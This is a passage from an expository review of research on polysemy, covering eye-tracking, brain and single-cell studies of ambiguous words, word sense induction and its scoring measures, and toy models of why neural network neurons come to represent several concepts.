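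Shen and Li directly compared the two kinds of word with 30 readers of Chinese. One homonym, *huoxing*, can mean Mars or sparks from a fire. A sentence might say that an astronaut saw *huoxing*, then mention either the beauty of the universe or the danger of fire. One polysemous word could mean the framework of a composition or the frame of a building. Readers slowed down when the two halves of a sentence favoured different meanings, and their eye movements followed a similar pattern for both kinds of word.

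This similarity is less surprising given the words tested. Volunteers had rated how related each word's two meanings were on a scale from 1 to 7. The homonyms averaged 2.72 and the polysemous words only 4.19, and the two ranges overlapped. Shen and Li were mostly comparing weakly related meanings with moderately related ones, and closely related senses might have produced different results.

A delay after a wrong guess does not prove that memory contains separate entries either. In Rodd's network, the senses of a word can be separate stable patterns within one basin, so moving from the wrong sense to the right one would still take time. Such a network could recognise *twist* quickly but switch between its senses slowly. Haber and Poesio also favour a mixed account, in which a polysemous word has one entry with its senses grouped inside it. They report that different types of polysemy affect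 processing differently, so one account may not fit all related senses.

### Brain activity and new meanings

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and can track word recognition almost millisecond by millisecond. *Number of Meanings and Number of Senses* (Huang and Lee, 2018) summarises the MEG studies, including work by Pylkkänen and colleagues. A signal that usually peaks about 350 milliseconds after a word appears came later for homonyms than for other words, and earlier for words with many senses than for words with few. The two kinds of ambiguity therefore seem to have opposite effects before people press a button to respond.

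Huang and Lee ran their own experiment on Chinese words made of two characters, in which the first character can be ambiguous by itself. *Hua*, for example, means "flower" in the word for a flower garden, but can also mean "to spend". Their 25 participants made lexical decisions about 120 such words. The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

| First character | Few senses | Many senses |
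|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 637 | 614 |
| Several meanings | 660 | 608 |

Having several unrelated meanings for a character slowed people by 23 milliseconds when the relevant meaning had few senses, but had no measurable effect when it had many. Similarly, the N400, a dip in the brain's electrical activity, was larger for characters with several meanings only when there were few senses. Related senses might strengthen one meaning enough for it to be selected easily over the others.

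Real ambiguous words always differ in history and use as well as in how related their meanings are. *The Effect of Semantic Similarity on Learning Ambiguous Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by teaching 23 Chinese speakers 105 invented words over three days. A third of the words had one meaning, a third had two related meanings ("war" and "soldier" for *soctur*), and a third had two unrelated meanings ("site" and "method" for *nalpew*). On a seven-point scale of relatedness, the related meanings averaged 6.21 and the unrelated ones 1.47, a much larger gap than in the eye-tracking study.

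Participants started learning each word's second meaning a day after the first. An unrelated second meaning produced a larger N400 than the first meaning had, which suggests that the first meaning interfered. A related one tended to produce a stronger late positive signal, which other researchers have linked to successful encoding in memory. This was only a tendency, so the evidence that unrelated meanings interfere is firmer than the evidence that related meanings help. Participants learned the two meanings in the same order and on the same schedule for both kinds of word, so practice and timing can't easily explain the difference.

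### Single cells that respond to several people

The closest human counterpart to a polysemantic neuron is a brain cell that responds to several people or places. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (2016), De Falco, Ison and colleagues looked for such cells in 49 neurosurgical patients. They recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, while each patient looked at about 100 pictures per session. They found 129 single cells that responded to more than one picture, along with 132 signals that combined several neighbouring cells.

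One signal, for example, responded to three of a patient's relatives and two celebrities. The patient's own ratings suggest that this grouping wasn't chance. Twelve of the patients had rated how strongly they connected some of the pictures with each other, and this patient linked both celebrities to one of the relatives. The pictures that triggered a response had an average association of 0.89 with each other, compared with 0.12 for pairs in which only one picture triggered a response.

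Across the 19 single cells with such ratings, pairs of pictures that triggered a response were significantly more associated than other pairs. For the full set of recordings, the researchers estimated association from how often two names appeared together on the web, and found a clear difference there too. Patients' own ratings separated the pictures better than the web-based estimates did, so an outside observer can evidently miss connections that matter to the patient.

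De Falco and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The effect was much stronger than that of visual similarity, and didn't depend on how familiar the pictures were. It also held within categories, so when a cell responded to two actors, they tended to be associated with each other. The patients were probably not just being reminded of one person by another, because the cells responded after 253 milliseconds on average, while an earlier study had found that responses to a remembered picture took 409.

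Even so, association makes a second response more likely but does not guarantee it. A cell that responded to one picture had about a 4 per cent chance of responding to a strongly associated picture and about a 1 per cent chance of responding to a weakly associated one. Suppose that 5 of the other pictures are strong associates and 90 are weak. The cell would then respond, on average, to 0.2 strong associates and 0.9 weak ones. Cells therefore prefer related concepts on average, but many individual cells could still respond to accidental combinations.

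These connections can also be newly learned. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) taught patients to associate pictures of a person and an unrelated place. Within a few trials, many cells that had responded to one picture began to respond to the other. The pictures are related by a shared episode rather than by resemblance, so the relation is closer to metonymy than to metaphor.

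Related senses can speed up people's decisions about whether something is a word and slow down their decisions about what it means. Relatedness therefore has no single effect to look for in artificial neurons, and a test of relatedness in a network has to specify what the network is using the activation for.

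## Finding word senses from usage

Linguists and psychologists usually start with a list of a word's senses. Word sense induction finds senses without such a list, by grouping a word's uses according to their contexts. Researchers who study a polysemantic neuron also lack a list of the concepts it responds to. Word sense induction gives a rough idea of how many senses a word has, but not whether they are related. *Bat* and *mouth* could each produce two clusters, although the animal and the baseball bat are unrelated senses, while the mouths of a person and a river are related ones.

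To find a word's senses from usage, researchers usually collect many occurrences of the word, represent each context as a list of numbers, group similar contexts into clusters and decide how many clusters to keep. They test the clusters by comparing them with the senses people have assigned to the same occurrences.

### Clustering contexts

In *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination*, Schütze (1998) started by counting how often words occur near each other. In an invented example, *judge* occurs 300 times near *legal* and 75 times near *clothes*, so its vector is (300, 75). The vector for *robe* is (133, 200). The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For *judge* and *robe* it is 0.74.

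The vector for *suit* combines its legal and clothing uses and lies somewhere between them, so the method also represents each occurrence separately. It adds up the vectors of the surrounding words, giving more weight to words that are concentrated in few documents. If those words include *law* and *statute*, the sum points towards *legal*. Two contexts can be similar even if they share no words, provided their words tend to occur near the same other words.

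The method then divides these context vectors into clusters. The centre of each cluster represents a sense, and the method assigns a new occurrence of *suit* to the nearest centre. The researcher chooses the number of clusters beforehand, and so decides how fine the senses should be. With two clusters, *space* divides into outer space and space as area or volume. With ten, office space and exhibition space also separate.

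Schütze trained the method on 17 months of *New York Times* articles and tested it on two other months. Half of the 20 test items were real ambiguous words. The other half were pseudowords, which Schütze made by replacing two unrelated phrases, such as *heart disease* and *reserve board*, with one artificial word. The right answer for each pseudoword use was the phrase in the original text. With two clusters, the best version of the method was right for 98.6 per cent of pseudoword uses and 80.8 per cent of real-word uses.

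For real words, the method got 95 per cent of the uses of *suit* right but only 56 per cent of the uses of *space*, the same as always choosing the more common sense. Schütze's explanation is that the method picks up topics, and the "area" sense of *space* can occur in almost any topic. Senses that belong to different topics are therefore easy to separate, whether or not their meanings are related.

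Unnamed clusters can still be useful. In a search experiment, matching queries and documents by cluster instead of by word improved average precision by 7.4 per cent.

### Clustering substitutes

Another approach represents a context by the words that could replace the ambiguous word. Amrami and Goldberg (2019), in *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction*, got these substitutes from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Plausible substitutes for *warm* would be *mild* in "warm summer evenings" and *friendly* in "a warm welcome".

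BERT's predictions sometimes depend too little on the original word. For *dogs* in "my dogs are brown", it might predict *eyes*, which fits the sentence but has little to do with dogs. Amrami and Goldberg therefore also had it fill the blank in "my dogs (or even …) are brown", and combined the two sets of predictions. They drew several samples of substitutes for each use, gave uninformative words less weight and clustered the samples. If a use's samples fall into different clusters, the use belongs partly to each.

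The method chooses the number of clusters by starting with ten for every word and merging any cluster that is the most likely choice for fewer than two uses into the nearest larger one. It then labels each remaining cluster with its most characteristic substitutes. One cluster for the verb *meet* had the labels *convene*, *group* and *crowd*, which suggest a meeting of many people. WordNet, the lexical database usually used as the standard, doesn't distinguish meetings by size.

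Amrami and Goldberg inspected the clusters by hand and found that most errors came from splitting one sense, merging several or relying too much on topic. *Multilingual Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* (2024) found that patterns like "or even" produce better clusters partly because they bring in words that often occur near the target but couldn't replace it, so the labels also need to be read with some care.

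Eyal, Sadde and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* to label all of English Wikipedia with word senses. They also showed that it can find senses specific to scientific writing that standard dictionaries may lack.

### Why scoring is difficult

Research groups have compared their methods in SemEval, a series of competitions with shared data. The organisers changed the measures several times because each one gave some poor solutions high scores. Manandhar and Klapaftis, for example, criticised the F-score from the 2007 competition because it didn't assess every cluster or all the members of each one. The 2010 competition used two measures with opposite biases, the paired F-score and the V-measure.

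Suppose a test contains ten uses of *bank*, seven financial and three about rivers. The paired F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over pairs of uses, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision (*P*) is the share of same-cluster pairs that have the same sense, and recall (*R*) is the share of same-sense pairs that are in the same cluster. A method that puts all ten uses in one cluster joins all 45 pairs, of which 24 have the same sense. Its precision is 0.53, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.70, although it has not separated the two senses. A method that gives each use its own cluster scores 0.

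The V-measure combines homogeneity, *h*, which is high if each cluster contains only one sense, with completeness, *c*, which is high if each sense is in only one cluster:

*h* = 1 − *H*(*S*|*C*)/*H*(*S*), *c* = 1 − *H*(*C*|*S*)/*H*(*C*), *V* = 2*hc*/(*h* + *c*).

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about a use's sense, and *H*(*S*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known. Putting all ten uses in one cluster leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so *h* and *V* are 0. Giving each use its own cluster makes *h* equal to 1 and *c* equal to 0.27, so *V* is 0.42, a fairly good score even though this method groups no two uses together.

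The same problem appears in real data. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) reports these scores out of 100 for the 2010 data. PolyLM is a language model that learns separate vectors for a word's senses.

| Method | Paired F-score | V-measure |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 63.5 | 0 |
| One cluster per use | 0 | 31.7 |
| Amrami and Goldberg | 70.7 | 38.9 |
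| PolyLM (large version) | 67.5 | 43.6 |

The 2013 competition allowed a use of a word to have several senses to different degrees, and researchers usually combine its two measures into one score. But when Amrami and Goldberg gave their method the correct number of senses for each word, the score rose by only about 0.5 points. They concluded that the score can't be used to tell whether a method has found a good number of clusters.

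They therefore compared the number of clusters for each word with its number of senses in the WordNet-based test data, and found a correlation of 0.43. When they converted the same data to the coarser senses of the *New Oxford American Dictionary*, the numbers of senses in the two human-made inventories had a correlation of only 0.47. This supports Kilgarriff's view that the right number of senses depends on the purpose.

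Mosolova and colleagues also point out that the competitions mostly tested ambiguous words, whereas in practice a method must also recognise words that have only one sense. They therefore took a more natural mixture of words from SemCor, a collection of English texts that people labelled with WordNet senses. Their measure, the B-cubed F-score, combines two quantities for each use of a word: the share of its cluster that has the same sense, and the share of all uses with that sense that are in its cluster. The single cluster for *bank* still scores 0.73, but the ten separate ones score only 0.33.

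On the final test words, putting all the uses of each word in one cluster scored 74.4. The best method without a dictionary scored 74.0, and the best method that used Wiktionary scored 76.0. Clustering did somewhat better on verbs, which tend to have more senses. Mosolova and colleagues also asked three language models to sort the uses directly. GPT-4o did best, but it scored only 66.9 on the development data, where a single cluster per word scored 73.6. All three models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

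These results arise partly because one cluster is correct for many words. The same could be true of neurons. If most neurons have one main function, as Cammarata's audit suggests, it will be hard for a method that clusters a neuron's inputs to do better than assuming each neuron has a single concept.

### One vector for all the senses

Language systems before BERT typically gave each word form a single vector, whatever it meant in context. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses, each weighted by how often that sense occurs.

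Their argument starts from a simplified model of text. Each short passage has a topic, represented by a vector *c*, and a word *w* with vector *v*_w appears with a probability proportional to exp(*c* · *v*_w). Words whose vectors point in the direction of the topic are therefore more likely. One can estimate the topic from a single word or from all the words in the passage, and the two estimates have to agree on average. From this, Arora and colleagues derive

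*v*_w ≈ *M* *u*_w,

where *u*_w is the average of the word vectors in all the passages that contain *w*, and *M* is a matrix that is the same for every word.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the uses of *bank* are financial and 30 per cent are about rivers. The average over all the passages that contain *bank* is then 0.7 times the average over the financial passages plus 0.3 times the average over the river passages. Multiplying by *M* keeps these weights, so

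*v*_bank ≈ 0.7 *v*_finance + 0.3 *v*_river,

where *v*_finance and *v*_river are the vectors the two senses would have if they were separate words. If these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector for *bank* is (0.7, 0.3). Its cosine is 0.92 with the financial sense and 0.39 with the river sense, so most of its nearest neighbours should be financial words.

The vector (0.7, 0.3) can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, including half of (1, 0.2) plus half of (0.4, 0.4). The vectors for other words help narrow down the possibilities. If *loan* is at (1, 0) and *creek* is at (0, 1), we can reproduce each word with just one of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but we would need both (1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) to reproduce either word.

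Sparse coding applies this idea to the whole vocabulary. It looks for a set of directions *a*ⱼ, which Arora and colleagues call atoms, and for coefficients *α* that minimise

Σ_w ‖*v*_w − Σⱼ *α*_wj *a*ⱼ‖²,

with at most five non-zero coefficients for each word. They used about 2,000 atoms for vectors with 300 dimensions. They chose this number by running the procedure several times from random starting points. Many of the same atoms reappeared, and merging the duplicates from two runs left a set of about the same size.

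The atoms for *tie* included one near *trousers* and *blouse*, one near *goalless* and *equaliser*, and one near *wires* and *cables*. Another, near *soprano* and *baritone*, was a mistake. In a separate test, the method had to pick a word's true senses out of 20 candidates, each described by eight related words. When it chose four, 65 per cent of its choices were correct and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers performed similarly.

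Arora and colleagues tested the weighted sum by merging random pairs of words, as Schütze had done with phrases, and training a new vector for each merged word. Across 1,000 pairs, the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.91 for one common type of word vector and 0.72 for another. For real ambiguous words, they estimated sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and examples. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the type of vector. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the closest combination of three others.

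The theory therefore holds up reasonably well, but it applies equally to related and unrelated senses. Randomly merged words are artificial homonyms, and the derivation doesn't require the senses to have anything in common. So even if a vector is a sum of several parts, that is no evidence that the parts are related.

Sparse coding doesn't count senses reliably either. Arora and colleagues allowed five atoms for every word, because extra atoms often picked up noise. The procedure also tends to describe a word with atoms that differ considerably from one another, so closely related senses may well share one. When they clustered the 2010 SemEval data, they had to choose the number of clusters. Going from two to five raised the V-measure from 6.1 to 11.5 and lowered the F-score from 58.6 to 46.4.

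This method decomposed words in the same way that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later decomposed activations. Sparse coding limits how many coefficients can be non-zero, while a standard SAE penalises their total size.

The two methods differ mainly in what they decompose. The single vector for *bank* contains all its senses, but an activation comes from one occurrence of the word, which usually has only one sense. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, points out that a modern language model gives *bank* the same initial vector whether it appears near "loan" or "river", then computes a different vector for each occurrence. The weighted sum doesn't necessarily describe these later vectors.

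### Concepts shared by several words

Atoms also connect different words. For example, the clothing sense of *tie* can use the same atom as *blouse*. Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) look for such connections directly in *To Word Senses and Beyond*. In their example, *trial* has different senses in "a fair trial" and "a trial of skill", and the second is the same concept as *test* in "a test of strength".

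Liétard and colleagues first cluster the uses of each word separately, then average the contextual embeddings in each cluster and cluster these averages across all words. They tested the method on 52,997 uses of 1,560 nouns in SemCor, where it reached a B-cubed F-score above 0.60 against WordNet's concepts. Using both stages worked better than using either alone, and comparing words with each other also improved the senses found for individual words.

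Without specific training, a language model's embeddings may place uses of a word close together largely because they share a form. In *CALE*, Liétard and Loiseau (2025) trained models to decide whether two uses, of the same word or of different words, express the same concept. *Distinguish* and *recognise* can both mean telling things apart, but *recognise* means something else when one government recognises another. One of the trained models averaged 86.4 per cent accuracy on pairs of different words but only 65.9 per cent on pairs with the same word, where guessing would give 50. The training shifted the embeddings from being arranged mainly by word towards being arranged by concept.

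### Embedding distances and people's ratings

If embeddings capture how related two senses are, the distances between the embeddings should match people's ratings of relatedness. Trott and Bergen (2021) tested this in *RAW-C* with ratings of 112 English words in 672 pairs of sentences. Each word appears in four sentences, two for each sense. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) classifies 318 of the 504 noun pairs as polysemous and 186 as homonymous. The raters agreed well with each other, with an average correlation of 0.79.

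Trott and Bergen compared the ratings with cosine distances between embeddings from BERT and an older model, ELMo. The distances correlated with the ratings, but they systematically underestimated how related people judged uses with the same sense to be and overestimated this for uses of homonyms with different senses.

*Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) found a similar pattern in Spanish. Its dataset, SAW-C, has 812 sentence pairs covering 102 nouns, such as *aceite*, "oil", which can be for cooking or for a car engine. 131 people rated the pairs from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). Pairs that used the noun in the same sense averaged 4.35, and pairs that used it in different senses averaged 2.11.

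BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, reached a correlation of 0.61 with the average ratings, while individual raters' correlation with everyone else averaged 0.77. Eleven other models made the same two errors as BETO, and none matched the agreement between people. The largest model did best, but all of these models are small by current standards, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The errors are partly statistical. Rivière and colleagues fitted a line to predict ratings from distances, and when the fit is imperfect, such a line gives predictions closer to the average than the real ratings. High ratings then come out too low and low ratings too high. Cosine distance alone explained 36 per cent of the variation in average ratings, while knowing only whether the sense was the same explained 61 per cent, and the two together explained 66 per cent. People seem to perceive a boundary between senses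 that the distances only partly capture.

Rivière and colleagues suggest that the initial vector for an ambiguous word mixes all its meanings, and that later layers don't completely separate them. This would explain why different senses look too similar. They measured correlations and didn't intervene on the models, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

BERT's distances may also leave out some of what people use to judge relatedness. *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022) measured how strongly people associate a word in context with perception and movement. Differences in these associations helped predict the English relatedness ratings, even after controlling for BERT's distances, whether the two uses had the same sense, and whether the word was polysemous or homonymous.

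### Measuring relatedness

A method can find the right clusters without identifying whether the senses are related. The usual scores don't measure this, because databases such as WordNet generally list related and unrelated senses in the same way, as Haber and Poesio point out. Confusing the animal and meat senses of *lamb* can lower a method's score as much as confusing the two unrelated senses of *bat*.

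Measuring relatedness requires a distance between clusters, such as the cosine distance between their centres, and a baseline, because cosines are hard to interpret by themselves. Vectors of word counts, like those for *judge* and *robe*, can never have a negative cosine. Liétard and Loiseau note that contextual embeddings often point in similar directions, so even unrelated items can have a high cosine.

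A cosine of 0.6 between the two senses of *mouth* would be good evidence that they are related if the senses of known homonyms averaged 0.3 and rarely exceeded 0.4, but it would be no evidence if homonyms also averaged 0.6. Homonyms make a better baseline than pairs of different words because their senses share a word form, as those of *mouth* do, and this may increase the cosine. To estimate the cosine expected for identical senses, researchers can randomly split the uses of a single sense and compare the two halves.

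Even with a good baseline, distance measures how differently people use two senses, and related senses can differ in use. *Chicken* usually means the animal in text about farms and the meat in recipes, so the two senses could look as far apart as those of a homonym. Unrelated senses can also occur in similar contexts. A restaurant review might mention a *date* in the dessert and a couple on a *date*.

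Counting how many words combine the same two atoms could help with cases like *chicken*, because all words share the same 2,000 or so atoms. If more words than chance would predict combined an atom for animals with one for cooking, as *chicken*, *lamb* and *salmon* might, the two senses would probably be related, even if the atoms were far apart.

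## Why training puts two concepts on one neuron

There are four main explanations for why a neuron responds to two concepts. The layer may have too few neurons for all its features, or the random weights at the start of training may favour the same neuron for both concepts. Either of these should mostly produce accidental sharing. The concepts may also often occur together, which should produce sharing between related concepts. The features' directions may not line up with the neurons, which can produce either kind of sharing.

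Nearly all the evidence comes from toy models, which are small networks trained on invented or simplified data. Because researchers choose the features, they can see where training puts each one.

### How one feature interferes with another

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number *f*ᵢ is the value of one feature, which is 0 if the feature is absent. The network multiplies each feature's direction *w*ᵢ by its value and adds up the results, which leaves fewer numbers than there were features. To restore feature *i*, it takes the inner product of this sum with *w*ᵢ and adds a fixed number *b*ᵢ, the bias. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with 0. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, separate the restored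 value into a feature's own contribution and the interference from other features:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ).

The inner product *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. Suppose two features have directions of length 1, and each has the value 1 when active. The table gives the restored values for a positive and a negative overlap.

| Inner product | Bias | Both features active | Only one active |
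|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.6 and 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.0 and 0 |

With the positive overlap, each feature adds 0.4 to the other and the bias subtracts 0.4, so the network restores both correctly when they occur together. If only one is active, the bias lowers it to 0.6. With the negative overlap, the network restores a feature correctly when it occurs alone, because the ReLU changes the absent feature's value from −0.4 to 0. When both are active, each reduces the other to 0.6.

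Negative overlap gives the lower average error unless the two features often occur together. Positive overlap produces a squared error of 0.16 whenever one feature occurs alone, and negative overlap produces an error of 0.32 whenever both occur. If two independent features are each active in 10 per cent of inputs, exactly one is active in 18 per cent and both are active in 1 per cent, so the average error is 0.029 for positive overlap and 0.003 for negative overlap. If the features always occurred together, positive overlap would produce no error.

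If the directions for two features had an inner product of 0 and there were no bias, both features would be restored correctly every time. But a layer can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any further feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

### Too many features for the layer

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using that dimension when each feature is independently active with probability *p*. If the network represents one feature and always treats the other as absent, its average error is *p*. If it gives the features the opposite directions 1 and −1, it makes mistakes only when both are active and cancel out, so its average error is 2*p*². Opposite directions give a lower average error whenever *p* is below one half.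 For features active in 5 per cent of inputs, they reduce it from 0.05 to 0.005.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained networks. They gave a network two dimensions for five features, weighted by importance in the training error. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A network without the ReLU can't remove negative interference, so it never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

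These experiments concern directions, so to examine neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to each of five neurons in the middle layer and gave the network ten features. When the features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active in 5 to 8 per cent of inputs, the five neurons represented eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, the networks had both kinds of neuron. These results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained for each setting, so a typical network may show a less clear pattern.

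Which features end up sharing? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, answer this by measuring the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself, which they call its capacity:

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)².

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in an equal and opposite pair has a capacity of ½. The capacities can't total more than the number of dimensions. Error is lowest when each unit of capacity goes to the feature that benefits most from it. Very important features therefore get a whole dimension, unimportant ones get nothing, and those in between share dimensions.

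Scherlis and colleagues worked out the exact allocation for a network that estimates a weighted sum of the squares of its features. If *v*ᵢ is a feature's weight in that sum, the best capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (*k* − 1)/(*k* − 3) · *v*ᵢ/*θ* − 2/(*k* − 3),

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. The threshold *θ* takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The number *k* is the kurtosis, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is zero in 10 inputs out of 11, and otherwise takes one of two equal and opposite values, has a kurtosis of 11.

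Suppose that four such features have weights of 5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the network has two dimensions. The threshold is then 1, and the capacities are 1, ½, ½ and 0. The first feature gets a dimension to itself, the two middle ones share the other, and the network does not represent the last. In the best solution, features never share a dimension if their kurtosis is 3 or less, which for this type of feature means that they are active in at least a third of inputs.

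This calculation depends only on each feature's importance and rarity. The features are independent by assumption, so those that share a neuron have nothing in common except similar importance. The sharing is therefore accidental, although the shortage of neurons that causes it is not.

Real concepts aren't independent of each other, and this affects which ones share a neuron. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of features that never occurred together, the features in each set tended to get opposite directions. Training should therefore favour putting concepts from different contexts on the same neuron, such as a term from marine biology and one from abstract algebra. People rarely need both meanings of *bat* at once, but no comparable process in English gave them the same word for that reason.

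Two concepts that share a neuron in several separately trained networks may not be related. Elhage and colleagues considered comparing such networks to find polysemantic neurons, assuming that the groupings would be random, but their results suggest that the data partly determine them. Two unrelated concepts could therefore share a neuron repeatedly because they never occur together. In a large model, though, so many unrelated pairs never occur together that the same pair should seldom recur for this reason alone.

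### Chance at the start of training

A neuron can become polysemantic even if the layer has room for every feature. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues trace this to a network's random initial weights. One neuron may happen to respond slightly to both dogs and aeroplanes, and training may then strengthen both responses.

Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through this process in a network similar to the first one that Elhage and colleagues used. It differs mainly in having at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the total size of the activations. Apart from a constant factor, training changes each feature's direction at the rate

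(1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²)*w*ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)*w*ⱼ − *λ* sign(*w*ᵢ).

The first term lengthens the direction until its length is 1. The second pushes it away from other directions that it positively overlaps with. The third comes from the penalty and moves every non-zero weight towards zero at the same speed.

Growth is proportional to a weight's size but the penalty is not, so large weights grow while small ones shrink. For example, if 1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖² is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.01, weights above 0.1 grow and those below shrink. The feature ends up on a single neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start.

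Two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of neurons. If those weights have the same sign, the features' inner product is positive and training pushes the smaller weight toward zero. If the signs are opposite, the inner product is negative and the ReLU zeroes out the interference, so training doesn't separate the features. With *n* features there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so we expect about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons.

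For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons in total, and 4 when there are 4,096. Experiments over this range fitted the estimate fairly well. Reducing the expected number to one would take around 16,000 neurons, more than 60 per feature.

The dog and aeroplane features give the neuron activations of opposite sign. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B would record this as two poles with one function each. The audit could therefore find few poles with unrelated functions even if many neurons share features in this way.

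The main weakness of the toy model is that each input contains only one feature. Dogs and aeroplanes would cancel out if they appeared together, but they never do, so this doesn't increase the network's loss. If inputs often contained both, training would tend to separate them. The assumption is a reasonable approximation because most pairs of unrelated concepts rarely occur together, but the report doesn't measure how quickly the effect disappears as co-occurrence increases.

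Noise during training may have a similar effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a proposal that this happens with dropout, which switches off neurons at random. A network that spreads a feature over several neurons can keep the feature when one of them is switched off, but more of those neurons then have to represent something else as well.

If chance decides which concepts share a neuron, the pairings should change with the starting weights. Finding the same two concepts on one neuron in many separately trained networks would be strong evidence against this explanation.

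### Directions that do not line up with neurons

As the toy layer with tennis and invoices showed, neurons can be polysemantic even when no features overlap. Shi and colleagues give a similar example. They start with two neurons, each representing one feature, and rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but rotating the directions back recovers the original activations exactly.

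Training provides some incentive to avoid putting two concepts on one neuron. A layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and Elhage and colleagues expect this to encourage features to line up with neurons, but not to guarantee it. A language model's layers also add their output to a running state, and no such function acts on that state. One could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would behave identically, so there is little reason to expect any single number in it to represent one concept.

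An arbitrary rotation would combine features regardless of their content, so it would produce accidental sharing. But sometimes a network needs a combination for its calculations. One way to multiply two numbers is to use the identity

*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4.

A network that calculates the cost of an order this way could have some neurons that respond to the price plus the quantity and others that respond to the difference between them. For a price of 3 and a quantity of 2, it would get (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A researcher who varied one input at a time would find that the same neuron responds to high prices and to large quantities. The network combines these concepts because the cost depends on both, even though they aren't similar. The two concepts are related in roughly the way that the building and the team called *school* are.

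### Concepts that occur together

Elhage and colleagues found that the amount of room in a network affects whether concepts that often occur together share neurons. They trained a network with 10 dimensions on two sets of 10 features, where all the features in a set were active at the same time. Training put the features within each set almost at right angles to each other, so features from different sets overlapped instead. In an image classifier, fur and ears might similarly get separate directions while fur overlaps with windows.

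This makes sense because features that are active together are most likely to interfere with each other. When there wasn't enough room to keep them at right angles, training put them side by side, with a positive overlap. When there was even less room relative to how often the features were active, training merged them. If features *a* and *b* merge, the network represents only their common part, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and loses the difference between them.

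In a test with three such pairs in two dimensions, all six features kept their own directions when they were active in up to about 5 per cent of inputs. As they became active more often, one pair merged, then two, then all three. Correlation can therefore produce either kind of sharing. With moderate room, related features stay apart and each overlaps with an unrelated one, but with less room the related features merge.

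Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of correlations in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common words such as prepositions. Each of their 1.6 million training samples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of the 10,000 words appeared. The network had to compress this list and then restore it, with each word as one feature.

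When the network had only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clusters, including verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

The formula for the restored value shows why a narrow layer helps. *December* and *Christmas* often appear in the same passage, and when they do, interference from *December* helps restore *Christmas*. When a passage mentions all the months, their contributions to *Christmas* almost cancel out, which avoids a false positive. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

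Weight decay favours such arrangements because they need smaller weights. Restoring every word separately requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of words, which is 10,000. If the network instead relies on the main patterns of co-occurrence, the squared lengths in the ideal case add up to the number of dimensions, which is 800 for the wider network.

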